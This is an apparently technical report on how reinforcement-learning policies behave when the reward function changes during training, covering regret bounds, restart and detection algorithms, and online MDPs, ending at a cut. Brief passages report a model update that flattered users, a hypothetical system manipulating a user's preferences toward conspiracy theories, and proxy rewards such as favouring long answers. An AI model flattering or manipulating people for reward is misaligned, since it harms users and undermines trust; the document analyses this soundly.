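# What policies learn when the reward function changes during training

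## What it means for the reward to change

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program to make decisions by scoring what it does. Unlike in supervised learning, where the program is given the right answer for each example, in RL the program acts and receives a score, and a training procedure then adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. RL has produced strong players of Go and video games, and developers now use it as a late stage in training chatbots. The score comes from a rule called the reward function, and most of the theory assumes that this rule stays the same throughout training. But developers of real systems revise it during training by adding or dropping terms or replacing outdated scoring models, so the final program is shaped by several scoring rules.

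### Basic terms

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) defines it by five items: a set of states, a set of actions, a function giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function r(s, a) that assigns a number to taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a robot in a maze, the states are the squares, the actions are the four directions, and the reward might be 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

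A policy gives the probability that the agent, the thing that acts, will take each action in each state. In a modern system the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. An episode is one run from start to end, such as one trip through the maze, one game or one conversation. The return is the total reward from some point onward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the discount favours speed. A policy's value function gives, for each state, the average return from starting there and following that policy. An optimal policy has the highest attainable value in every state, and a finite MDP always has at least one. A policy is optimal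 only relative to a reward function, so the best route through the same maze may change when the reward does.

The reward is an input to the learning algorithm, which changes the policy's parameters. Murphy writes acting and learning as separate equations. The policy maps the agent's internal state to an action, while the learning algorithm takes the old parameters, the state, the action and the reward, and returns new parameters. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training of ChatGPT similarly. The company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The rating does not need to appear in the text that the model processes. A policy can therefore go through all of training without receiving its reward as an input, although a designer may choose to feed past rewards back in. Turner's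 *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) starts from this mechanism and argues that trained policies will not, in general, aim at reward. Other researchers dispute this conclusion.

In a fixed MDP, the agent learns toward a fixed target. Zhang, Imani and Lan (2026), in *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates*, point out that when the MDP changes during learning, the agent has to track a moving target, and errors can persist even when each change is small.

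### How rewards change

Researchers call any such change non-stationarity. Run and Ding (2026) argue in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that the term is too broad to support comparisons between studies. They ask each study to state what changes, in what pattern over time, and how directly the agent can observe it. Transitions, available actions and observations can all change, sometimes together with the reward. This report covers reward drift, meaning any change over training in the function that scores behaviour. Cases differ in speed, timing relative to episodes, cause, and whether the policy's input contains any sign of the change.

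A reward can change suddenly. In an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release. The company's early assessment was that several changes, including this signal, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Because OpenAI made the changes together, we cannot tell from this episode how much effect the ratings had on their own.

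Designers can also change a reward gradually. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports on OpenAI Five, which played a video game in teams of five. A setting called "team spirit" determined how much each player's reward depended on the whole team's results instead of its own. In a later training run called Rerun, the engineers raised it from 0.3 to 0.8 over a day or two, starting on day 13. They had learned to be careful from a different kind of change, when they gave the model control of an action that a script had previously managed, all at once. The model used the action badly at first, then adapted its whole strategy to games in which everybody did the same, and its skill dropped.

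How fast the reward changes only partly determines how hard it is to learn. Zhang and colleagues show that two environments with similar total drift can differ greatly in difficulty. A small shift in the reward can leave the optimal policy unchanged when one action is clearly best, but reverse the order of two actions that are nearly tied.

Timing relative to episodes matters too, and *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls change between episodes "inter-episode" and change inside one "intra-episode". The retraining of a language model's reward model is the main practical instance of change between episodes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, developers fit a second model to those comparisons, and the second model then supplies the reward. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set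 out the repeated version step by step:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each of a set of instructions.
2. A labeller marks the better response in each pair. In their experiments a large model stands in for the human.
3. The developers fit a reward model R to the labels, under the assumption that the probability of preferring response y₀ to y₁ is 1 / (1 + exp(R(y₁) − R(y₀))). A bigger gap in score means a more lopsided preference.
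4. The learning algorithm trains the policy against R, with a penalty for straying far from its starting point.
5. The new policy writes new responses, and the cycle begins again.

The reward model stays fixed within a training round, and developers replace it between rounds. They do this because training pushes the policy towards responses unlike any that the reward model learned from, where its scores become unreliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that production systems rarely stop after a single pass and that developers keep updating preference data, safety policies and reward models.

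Change within an episode is less familiar, but *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it deliberately. At each turn of a conversation, one model writes a new rubric, a list of scoring criteria, based on the conversation so far, and another model scores the policy's candidate replies against it. All the candidates for a given turn are scored on the same criteria, so the comparison is fair, but a reply that would score well early in the conversation may score badly later.

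Khetarpal and colleagues call a change passive when it would happen whatever the agent did, and active when the agent's behaviour influences it. The move from 0.3 to 0.8 in Rerun was passive because the engineers had planned the schedule beforehand. In the original OpenAI Five run, they had adjusted such settings when they saw improvement level off, so the change was partly a response to the agent. Iterated RLHF is active in a stronger sense, because the policy's own responses are the data for the next reward model. Newer methods link the reward and the policy more closely. *EvoLM* (2026) alternates between updating the policy and updating a rubric-writing model on comparisons between the policy's outputs. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the two against each other within every training step, on the grounds that a fixed rubric is often too harsh early in training to distinguish between weak answers.

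An active change can also work by changing a person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user, Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob scores the exposure at −100 in his natural state and at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. If Bob's preferences at each step determine the reward for that step, then over any horizon longer than two steps the optimal policy is always to expose him, because the system receives −100 only once and +100 at every later step.

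Bob's case differs from iterated RLHF in when the reward changes, and this affects what training reinforces. Bob's opinions change during the episode, so the return from the exposure includes the later, friendlier scores, and an ordinary learning algorithm will credit the exposure for them. In the rounds that Wolf and colleagues describe, the new reward model arrives after the episode ends, and the usual update credits a response only with the score it received at the time. The responses do shape the next reward model, but the policy gets no credit for that effect.

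The remaining difference is whether the change is visible, meaning that the policy's input shows which reward is in force. The goal-conditioned policies that Murphy describes, for example, take the current goal as an input along with the state. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a commercial example. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which a written instruction ahead of the conversation switched on, and OpenAI applied a reward for that style only when the instruction was present. The reward turned out to favour metaphors involving goblins and gremlins. During training, mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in conversations with and without the instruction. Showing the active reward in the input evidently does not guarantee that the learned behaviour will depend on which reward is active.

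A hidden reward is one that is active but not shown to the agent. In iterated RLHF, the policy receives an instruction but is not told which round's reward model will score its answer. In an intermediate case, which Run and Ding call partially observable, the agent receives rewards as it acts, and a few surprising ones can reveal that the scoring has changed. Only a policy whose input or memory includes past rewards can detect the change this way.

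### Four outcomes and a small example

A minimal case has one state, three actions and two reward functions.

| Action | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Right | 0 | 1 |

Suppose training uses reward 1 and then reward 2. The policy may follow the latest reward and switch from Left to Right. Or it may average the two rewards. With equal weights, Left and Right are each worth 0.5 and Middle is worth 0.6, so the policy chooses Middle, which is not the best action under either reward.

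A policy may also learn to infer which reward is active and act on that inference, so that its choice of action depends on the evidence so far. Or it may come to pursue a proxy, something correlated with reward in training, in place of reward. In the simplest version, from Turner's essay, the goal is the only red object in the training environment, so whatever selects for reaching the goal selects equally for reaching red objects. Changing the reward removes some proxies and leaves others. For example, Wolf and colleagues list overrating long answers among the commonly reported faults of reward models. If successive reward models share this fault, they all reward writing at length, and replacing one with another does nothing to discourage it.

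A large network could show more than one of these outcomes, tracking the current reward in one kind of task and relying on an old proxy in another. It can also be hard to tell the outcomes apart using only behaviour during training. A policy that chooses Right after the switch may have had its parameters rewritten, or it may have detected the new reward and responded to it.

### The learning algorithm and the frozen policy

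We can separate those two explanations by stopping the learning algorithm and observing what the policy does with its parameters fixed. Suppose the policy in the example doesn't take rewards as input, and we freeze a copy of it just before the switch to reward 2. The copy will keep choosing Left however many zeros it collects, while the learning algorithm may move the original policy to Right. In that case, the algorithm follows the latest reward, but none of the policies it produces do so once frozen.

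Much of the theory of changing rewards concerns the learning algorithm. For instance, a bound on dynamic regret limits how much reward the algorithm loses over a whole run compared with using the best policy at each moment. The bound applies to the sequence of policies the algorithm produces as it learns, so it does not guarantee that any one of them would adapt after training stops.

A policy with frozen parameters can adapt if its input contains evidence of the change. Run and Ding study adaptive policies, whose parameters stay fixed during use and whose behaviour changes only through the context, the record of actions, rewards and other feedback that the policy receives. To test for this ability, they propose pairing the same observation with different histories and checking whether the choice of action shifts in the direction the histories support. They add that recovery from a change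 is not evidence of this ability if it happens only because someone kept training the system. A failure to recover does not prove that the network lacks the capacity either, because the context may have held the wrong evidence, or training may never have included a case in which old evidence stopped being true.

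## Following the current reward: dynamic regret

A learning algorithm that tracks a changing reward function has to discard some of what it learned under the old one, and it collects less reward while it learns the new one. Theorists have worked out how large this loss must be. Much of their work starts from bandit problems, the simplest RL setting, in which there is one state and the agent learns each action's average reward by trying it.

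### Regret and the variation budget

Regret is the reward that an algorithm misses compared with some benchmark. Suppose training lasts T rounds, where a round is a single action in a bandit problem and may be a whole episode in an MDP. Let f_t(π) be the expected reward of policy π under the reward function in force in round t, and let π_t be the policy that the algorithm uses in that round. Dynamic regret compares the algorithm with the best policy for each round:

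D-Reg(T) = Σ_t [ max_π f_t(π) − f_t(π_t) ]

Static regret is an easier standard that compares the learner with the single policy that does best over the whole run. In the three-action example, suppose that reward 1 applies for half the run and reward 2 for the other half. Always choosing Middle earns 0.6 per round, and no fixed policy earns more, so its static regret is zero. Its dynamic regret is 0.4 per round, because the best action at each moment earns 1. Theorists look for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

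No algorithm can keep up with a reward that changes without limit, so the theory caps the total change. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, define the variation budget for rewards as

B = Σ_t max_{s,a} | r_{t+1}(s, a) − r_t(s, a) |

The reward variation budget adds up, over the run, the largest change in any entry of the reward function at each step. Switching from reward 1 to reward 2 uses 1 unit of this budget, since the reward for Left falls by 1 and the reward for Right rises by 1. Eight such switches use 8 units, as does a slow drift whose steps add up to 8. A second budget covers changes in the transition probabilities.

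Cheung and colleagues also assume that the rewards vary independently of the agent's behaviour, so their results cover passive change but not iterated RLHF.

### How often to restart

The simplest way to follow a changing reward is to discard everything every W rounds and start learning again. This has two costs.

The first is relearning. Because rewards are noisy, an agent needs about 1/ε² samples to tell apart two actions whose average rewards differ by ε. After W rounds it can detect differences of about 1/√W, so it loses about that much reward per round, or √W over the block. The run contains T/W blocks, so the total loss from relearning is about T/√W.

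The second is drift within a block, where the agent averages rewards from slightly different reward functions. If the reward moves by b during the block, the average can be wrong by up to b, and the agent can lose reward of order b in each of the W rounds. The values of b add up to at most B over the run, so drift adds about B·W to the regret.

The total is T/√W + B·W. A longer block lowers the relearning cost and raises the drift cost. The two are equal when W = (T/B)^(2/3), and each is then B^(1/3)T^(2/3). For a run of T = 1,000,000 rounds with B = 8, the formula gives:

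| Block length W | Relearning, T/√W | Drift, B·W | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 800 | 100,800 |
| 2,500 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 40,000 | 5,000 | 320,000 | 325,000 |

The best block length is about 2,500 rounds, which means 400 restarts. Regret is then of order 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, out of a total reward of at most 1,000,000.

For bandits, no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. Cheung and colleagues show that their method reaches B^(1/3)A^(1/3)T^(2/3) when there is one state and A actions, which matches an earlier lower bound. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extends the restart strategy to MDPs with S states and episodes of H steps. Its algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. At every restart, it resets these estimates to the highest possible value,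 so every action looks worth trying. Mao and colleagues prove a regret bound of order S^(1/3)A^(1/3)B^(1/3)H·T^(2/3), where B now includes changes in transitions. Their lower bound for any algorithm is smaller by a factor of only H^(1/3).

If the reward changes at a steady rate, so that B = cT, the same formula gives a best block length of (1/c)^(2/3), which no longer grows with T, and regret of c^(1/3)T. For example, if the reward moves by 0.001 per round, the agent should restart about every 100 rounds, and it loses around 0.1 in reward per round however long it trains. The lower bound has the same dependence on B and T, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against such drift. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) concludes that sublinear regret under gradual change is possible only if the drift per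 round shrinks to zero fast enough.

These are worst-case results, and a large budget does not always mean a hard problem. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the single budget with three quantities: the length of the MDP's path, how sharply the rate of drift changes, and how close the best actions come to being tied. They estimate these quantities to adjust the learning rate during training, and report lower regret than with matched fixed settings, mainly when the environment oscillates or the best action switches often.

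Sudden changes separated by long stable periods are also easier to handle than the budget implies. An agent that knew when each change happened could restart at those times. With L stable periods of length T/L, its regret would be about √(T/L) in each, or √(LT) in total. Eight changes create nine periods, so regret would be about 3,000 instead of 20,000.

### Three ways to forget

Restarting is one of three common ways to forget old observations. A sliding window keeps only the most recent W observations. Discounting keeps them all but multiplies the weight of each past observation by a number slightly below 1 every round. With a factor of 0.9996, an observation from 2,500 rounds ago counts about 37% as much as a new one. (This is separate from the discount factor γ, which reduces the weight of future rewards.) All three methods require choosing how fast to forget. If an agent forgets too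 quickly, its estimates are noisy because they rest on few samples, and if it forgets too slowly, they reflect a reward that no longer applies.

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, report that several papers on forgetting in linear bandits, where the reward is a linear function of an action's features, claimed the T^(2/3) rate because of the same technical flaw in their proofs. The corrected bounds grow as T^(3/4). *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026) studies discounting in both bandits and MDPs, and bounds dynamic regret through the errors in the learned model's predictions.

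A sliding window that works well in a bandit can fail in an MDP. Cheung and colleagues show this for a windowed version of UCRL2, an algorithm that estimates rewards and transitions from data. UCRL2 chooses the most favourable MDP consistent with the data, allowing for sampling error, and follows the best policy for it. Its regret guarantee depends on the MDP's diameter, the expected number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect.

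Their counterexample has two states with two actions in each. At any moment, one action moves the agent to the other state and the other action keeps it where it is, so the true diameter is 1. The actions swap roles three times within the window, and the agent happens to choose the one that currently stays put almost every time. The window then holds about W records of staying and only two of crossing. When these records are averaged, both actions appear unlikely to move the agent to the other state, and the estimated diameter grows in proportion to W. Each record is accurate, but the average combines periods in which the same action had different effects.

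This failure comes from drifting transitions. If only the reward drifted, the agent's reward estimate would be out of date, but what it had learned about moving between states would still hold.

Cheung and colleagues fix this with confidence widening, which adds a margin η to the range of transition probabilities that the algorithm considers, so that it includes MDPs in which crossing is easier than the data suggest. If the true transitions lie within the wider range, the estimated diameter stays bounded. If they lie outside it, they must have moved by more than η, which uses up a good part of the transition budget and so cannot happen often. The resulting regret bound is of order D·(B_r + B_p + 1)^(1/4)·S^(2/3)·A^(1/2)·T^(3/4), where D is the largest diameter and B_r and B_p are the budgets for rewards and transitions. Leaving out D, S and A, the bound is about 55,000 in the running example,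 compared with 20,000 for a bandit. RestartQ-UCB avoids the problem because it learns action values directly, without estimating the transitions.

### Forgetting without knowing the drift

Choosing W = (T/B)^(2/3) requires knowing B, which is usually unknown in advance. Cheung and colleagues use a second learning algorithm that divides the run into blocks, tries a different window length and margin in each, and favours the settings that earn the most reward. Wei and Luo object that this adds overhead and leads to a worse rate than necessary. They also point out that fixed restarts, windows and discounts achieve at best a regret of L^(1/3)T^(2/3) when there are L stable periods, even if the designer knows L. For nine periods this is about 20,800, compared with 3,000 for well-timed restarts. To do better, an algorithm must detect the changes.

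Their algorithm, MASTER, is a wrapper that turns a learning algorithm designed for a fixed environment into one that handles change. It runs many copies of the base algorithm over different time spans:

1. MASTER takes a block of 2ⁿ rounds and divides it into slots of every length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2ⁿ.
2. It schedules a fresh copy of the base algorithm in each slot at random, with short slots less likely to receive one. In a block of 1,024 rounds, each of the 64 slots of length 16 has a chance of about 1 in 8, so about eight of them receive a copy.
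3. At any moment, the copy with the shortest scheduled span acts and learns, while the others pause.
4. Each copy also produces an optimistic estimate of the best reward available. MASTER restarts everything if a copy earns far more than an earlier estimate allowed, or if rewards fall far below the estimates.

Short copies are needed because an agent that has settled on one action stops trying the others. Suppose Left keeps paying 0.9 while Right rises from 0 to 1. An agent that always chooses Left observes no change, but a copy with no memory will try Right. Short copies can detect only large changes, so longer ones are used to detect smaller changes.

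Wei and Luo state a bound of order min{√(LT), B^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T} for bandits and episodic MDPs, without requiring L or B as inputs. Specialised algorithms from 2019 had already come close to this rate for some bandit problems without those inputs. MASTER was attractive because the same wrapper would work for a wide range of RL problems.

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli checked what the bound means once the constants are included. MASTER restarts only when a difference in average reward crosses a threshold, and because rewards lie between 0 and 1, that difference cannot exceed 1. The threshold for a copy earning more than expected is at least 54·(log₂T + 1)·log(T/δ)/√T, where δ is a small probability of error. It stays above 1 until T reaches about 1.24 billion, which the paper gives as the minimum for MASTER's detection to work. (The test for falling rewards has a threshold a third as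 high, so by the paper's condition it could in principle fire from about 80 million rounds.) With the settings that Wei and Luo propose for a two-armed bandit, the minimum rises to 143 billion.

The regret bound has a similar problem. With its constants, it is at least 24·(log₂T + 1)·log T·√T·(1 + 15 log T). Regret can never exceed T, and this bound is larger than T until T reaches about 4×10¹⁴, so it is trivial for shorter runs. For the running example of one million rounds, the bound is about 1.4 billion. Gerogiannis and colleagues find that in these shorter runs MASTER behaves like an algorithm that restarts at random.

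Those criticisms leave the claimed rate of growth intact, but *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) later reported an error in the proof of that rate. MASTER decides by independent random draws which slots receive a copy. A key lemma calculates the probability of these draws conditional on an event that changes their probabilities, but it still uses the original ones. Gerogiannis and colleagues show that dropping the condition does not give the claimed probability either, and they know of no way to fix the argument. MASTER might still achieve the stated rate, but on their account the published proof does not establish it.

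### Restarting less and detecting more

*Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) argues that RestartQ-UCB is inefficient because it forgets everything when it restarts, and restarts on a fixed schedule whether or not anything has changed. The paper proposes three modifications. A partial restart raises each value estimate only by the most that the true value could have moved, given the variation budget. An adaptive restart happens only if the forecast reward for the rest of the run is higher with a restart, after subtracting the reward lost to relearning, than with the present policy. This is rare near the end of a run. A selective restart resets only some of the estimates. Dynamic regret fell by up to 74% in one test environment and 91% in another, relative to RestartQ-UCB. The evidence covers only two small environments,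 and partial restarts still require knowing the variation budget.

*DARLING* replaces MASTER's indirect tests with a direct search for changes. At regular intervals, the algorithm pauses the learner for one episode and chooses actions at random. It uses these episodes only to check whether the average reward or the transitions have shifted for any combination of state, action and step, and restarts the learner if they have. In a finite MDP with N abrupt changes over T episodes, Gerogiannis and colleagues prove regret of order √(SAH³NT), and that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The regret guarantee requires that changes be far enough apart to detect, and that random actions reach every state with some minimum probability. In experiments of 50,000 episodes with an average of up to 659 changes, *DARLING* collected more reward than the competing methods, including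 MASTER, although almost all the tests violated these conditions.

Whether detection works better than discounting can depend on how fast the rewards drift. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, compared a similar detect-and-restart method with a discounting method on three types of bandit problem whose rewards drifted at random in every round. They gave the discounting method an advantage by telling it the true amount of variation. When the drift was small, discounting still did much worse, with 7.3 times as much regret in one type of problem. As the drift grew, discounting became the better method in two of the three types. The researchers suggest that slow drift looks almost stationary over the period the learner relies on, so occasional restarts are enough, whereas fast drift spoils the estimates before the detector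 has enough evidence to act.

The speed of forgetting also matters when the agent only needs to estimate a changing value. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, studies an estimate that moves a fixed fraction η towards each new noisy observation. The bound on total squared error has a noise term that grows in proportion to η and a term for the estimate's lag behind the changing value, which shrinks as 1/η². Khodadadian measures change by the sum of squared movements, so a jump of 1 contributes 1, but the same distance covered in a million equal steps contributes only a millionth. With the best η, the error is within a constant factor of a lower bound over a certain range of drift, and that lower bound holds even for methods that can see future observations. This result only covers the accuracy of estimates, and an agent with accurate estimates can still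 choose badly.

### The cost of recomputing

Regret measures lost reward but not computing time. An agent could learn exactly what had changed and still need a long time to work out how to respond. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, find that updating the solution of an MDP after a change to even a single state–action pair takes, in the worst case, time almost proportional to the number of states. Applications of RL often have a huge number of states, so updating can take about as much computation as starting again.

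A local change can have such wide effects because a state's value depends on everything that can follow it. Opening a door near the exit of a maze can change the best direction in most other squares. Papadimitriou and Peng build an MDP in which keeping up with a sequence of such changes would solve a problem that computer scientists believe is hard. The result assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that, roughly, no method for deciding whether a logical formula can be true is much faster than trying every possibility. The task is hard even when the algorithm only has to distinguish an optimal value of at least H/4 from one of at most H/100.

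The abstract states the result for a change in either the transition probabilities or the reward of one state–action pair, but the proof changes transitions. The result also averages the computation over a long sequence of changes chosen to be difficult, so a typical reward revision may need much less. The paper includes a conjecture, but no proof, that something similar holds when a neural network approximates the values.

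Adding an action to the MDP takes much less computation than changing an existing one. A new action can raise the value of a state but never lower it, so the algorithm can propagate only the significant increases. The computation per addition then depends on the episode length and the required accuracy, not on the number of states. For changes to existing entries, Papadimitriou and Peng suggest exploring further after each change and restarting from scratch when this stops helping.

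### What a regret bound covers

A regret bound covers the whole sequence of policies, so an algorithm in the running example can have a total regret of 20,000 and still choose very poorly early in each of the 400 blocks. Each full restart removes any influence of earlier rewards, so after a million rounds the final policy depends on at most the last 2,500. With discounting, the influence of earlier rewards fades gradually. Large neural networks usually learn differently. The network that OpenAI trained to play Dota 2 kept its parameters while engineers changed its reward, so the bounds for restarting algorithms do not apply to it. Ordinary gradient training has no built-in way to forget an old reward, and how fast it forgets is a separate question.

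A policy that takes past rewards as input can do part of what the learning algorithm normally does. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can approximate MASTER. Such a network could follow a changing reward with its parameters fixed, although any regret guarantee based on MASTER's is also affected by the error in MASTER's proof. For the other algorithms here, low dynamic regret is evidence about how quickly the learning procedure replaces one policy with another, but not about what any of those policies aims at. A policy that has learned only to choose Right earns the same reward under reward 2 as one that chooses Right because it expects a high score.

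## Averaging past rewards: the best fixed policy

An algorithm can achieve low static regret without tracking every change in the reward. Low static regret means earning about as much over the whole run as the best fixed policy, and it is possible even if the reward changes every round. The algorithm learns policies suited to the average of past rewards, and several widely used RL updates average in the same way.

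### Online MDPs and static regret

In an online MDP, the states, actions and transition probabilities stay the same, but a new reward function r_t applies in each round t. *Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) gives the example of a shop manager who decides in each period how many items to order. The stock level is the state and the order is the action. The manager can model demand, but prices and storage costs change for reasons outside the shop.

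In their model, the agent knows the transition probabilities from the start. After acting in round t, it sees all of r_t, including the rewards for actions it did not take, but it knows nothing about future rewards. Theorists call the rewards adversarial, meaning that a guarantee has to hold for every possible reward sequence.

Static regret uses the same f_t(π) as dynamic regret, the expected reward of policy π in round t:

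Reg(T) = max_π Σ_t f_t(π) − Σ_t f_t(π_t)

The only difference is that the maximum is now outside the sum, so one policy must be used for all T rounds. No variation budget is needed. *Dynamic Regret of Online Markov Decision Processes* (2022) objects that in a changing environment there may be no single policy that does well, and then matching the best one is not much of an achievement.

### The best fixed policy and the average reward

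If the transitions are fixed, the best fixed policy in hindsight is the optimal policy for the average of all the reward functions. The proof takes five steps:

1. Run a fixed policy π for a long time. Let d_π(s, a) be the share of rounds in which the agent is in state s and takes action a. These shares add up to 1.
2. The shares depend on the policy and the transitions. They do not depend on the reward, because π does not take the reward as an input. The same d_π therefore applies in every round.
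3. The average reward of π in round t is Σ_{s,a} d_π(s, a) · r_t(s, a), which is linear in r_t.
4. Add this up over all T rounds and change the order of the sums. The total is Σ_{s,a} d_π(s, a) · Σ_t r_t(s, a), or T · Σ_{s,a} d_π(s, a) · r̄(s, a), where r̄ is the average reward function.
5. Every fixed policy's total is thus T times its value under r̄, so the policy with the highest total is also the optimal policy for r̄.

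For example, take a policy that spends 70% of its time on one state–action pair and 30% on another. If the first pair gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0 in one round, and these rewards swap in the next, the policy gets 0.7 and then 0.3. Under the average reward, both pairs give 0.5, so the policy gets 0.5 in each round and the same total.

The order of the rewards does not affect which fixed policy is best. In the three-action example, Middle is best whether the reward switches once, halfway through, or alternates every round.

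Step 3 ignores the opening rounds, when the agent's state still depends on where it started. Yu, Mannor and Shimkin (2009), in *Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes*, show that this adds at most 2eγ to the total, where e is about 2.72 and γ is the mixing time, a measure of how many rounds it takes for the starting state to stop mattering. With a mixing time of 10 rounds, this is at most about 54 units of reward, however long the run is.

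The equivalence fails in MDPs where the effect of the starting state never fades. In a counterexample from Yu and colleagues, the agent alternates between two states whatever it does. One state gives a reward of 1 in even rounds and the other gives 1 in odd rounds. Each state's average reward is 0.5, but the agent receives 1 in every round or 0 in every round, depending on where it starts. Chandrasekaran and Tewari (2022), in *Learning in Online MDPs*, handle such cycles when transitions are deterministic by summing the losses separately for each position in the cycle.

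### An expert algorithm in every state

The equivalence suggests a simple method, which is to use in each round the optimal policy for the sum of past rewards. An adversary can choose rewards that make this method fail. Suppose there are two actions, A and B. In the first round, A gives a reward of 0.5 and B gives 0. In each later round, the action with the lower sum of past rewards gives 1 and the other gives 0. The method picks the wrong action in every round from the second onwards and gets no reward in those rounds, while always choosing A would get about half the available reward.

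Adding random noise to the sums before choosing prevents this, because the adversary can no longer predict the choice. Even-Dar and colleagues analyse this "follow the perturbed leader" approach for MDPs. Yu and colleagues reduce computation by recomputing the policy only at the start of each phase and making the phases gradually longer, but regret then grows roughly as T^(3/4).

Even-Dar and colleagues obtain a better rate from the theory of prediction with expert advice, in which a learner chooses among n advisers in every round and wants to do about as well as the best of them. A standard method, weighted majority, keeps a weight for each expert and raises it by a larger factor the more that expert's advice would have earned. Its regret is of order √(T log n). Treating every policy as an expert would be hopeless, since an MDP with only 20 states and 3 actions has about 3.5 billion deterministic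 policies. Their algorithm, MDP-E, uses the actions as experts instead:

1. Put a separate copy of weighted majority in every state, with the available actions as its experts.
2. In round t, the probabilities in all these copies together form the policy π_t. The agent acts on it and then sees r_t.
3. For every state s and action a, compute the action value Q_t(s, a). This is the total reward, above π_t's average, that the agent would collect by starting in s, taking a, and following π_t from then on, if the reward stayed at r_t.
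4. In each state, multiply the probability of each action by exp(η·Q_t(s, a)), where η is a learning rate, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The copies need action values because an action's immediate reward doesn't include its effect on later rewards. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, a step in the right direction gets no immediate reward.

The proof also relies on action values. For any fixed policy π, the gap in average reward between π and π_t equals the gap between the Q_t values of their actions, averaged over the states that π visits. How often π visits each state is the same in every round, so the total regret is a weighted average of the regrets of the separate copies, each of which is small.

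The remaining problem is that, after a policy change, the agent takes a while to reach the states where the new policy would normally put it. This lag is small because weighted majority changes its probabilities slowly, by at most about √(log A / t) in round t, where A is the number of actions.

The largest term in the resulting bound on total regret is 4τ²√(T log A), where τ is the mixing time as Even-Dar and colleagues define it. The number of states does not appear. With 3 actions, a mixing time of 5 and a million rounds, this term is about 105,000, or roughly 0.1 per round. With 100 times as many rounds, it falls to roughly 0.01 per round.

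### Choosing visit frequencies directly

Later methods work directly with the table of shares d(s, a), called an occupancy measure. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (2020) sets out which tables are possible when training consists of episodes. The entries for each step must add up to 1, and the probability of arriving in a state must equal the probability of acting from it at the next step. The table must also be consistent with the true transitions. Dividing each entry by the total for its state gives the policy.

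The advantage is that reward is linear in the table, though not in the policy's action probabilities. The possible tables also form a convex set, so any weighted average of two possible tables is also possible. Choosing a table in each episode is then a standard online optimisation problem.

In 2013 Zimin and Neu introduced O-REPS, an algorithm that solves it this way. After each episode, O-REPS chooses a table that scores well under the latest reward function without moving far from the previous table. The distance is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The static regret of O-REPS over K episodes of H steps is of order H√(K log(SA)), where S is the number of states. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) points out that O-REPS has almost the same update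 as Relative Entropy Policy Search, an RL method from 2010. The main difference is that the 2010 method puts a hard limit on the distance.

O-REPS needs to know the transition probabilities. *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (2019) removes this requirement by keeping a range of transition probabilities that fit the data and choosing from all the tables they allow. The transitions still have to stay the same throughout.

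Regret depends on how much of the reward function the agent sees. Chandrasekaran and Tewari compare results for MDPs in which the agent can get from any state to any other, but its starting state may have lasting effects under some policies. If the agent sees the full reward function each round, regret of order √T is possible, although for random transitions their algorithm is slow and needs a state in which the agent can wait. If it sees only the rewards it receives, the best possible rate is T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, this means a regret of 10,000 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds.

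### Action probabilities from summed values

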